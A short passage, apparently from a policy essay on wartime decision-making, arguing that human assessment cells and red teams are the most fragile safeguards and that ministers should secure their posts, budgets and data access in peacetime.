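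The assessment cell and the red team rank lowest because they depend on people whom a government can reassign, ignore or cut off from data. The evidence for this is stronger than for anything else in the table. Cells that report to a leader who wants the answer can do much better, as the Butt Report shows.

Ministers should not, however, decide where to focus their effort by how durable each safeguard is. A limit on optimization still holds when the objective is wrong, and a points table can be re-weighted every month without anyone asking whether casualties will end the war. People in an assessment cell or a red team can ask that question. Their work is the easiest to lose once fighting starts, so ministers should secure their posts, budgets, access to data and right to a reply in peacetime.
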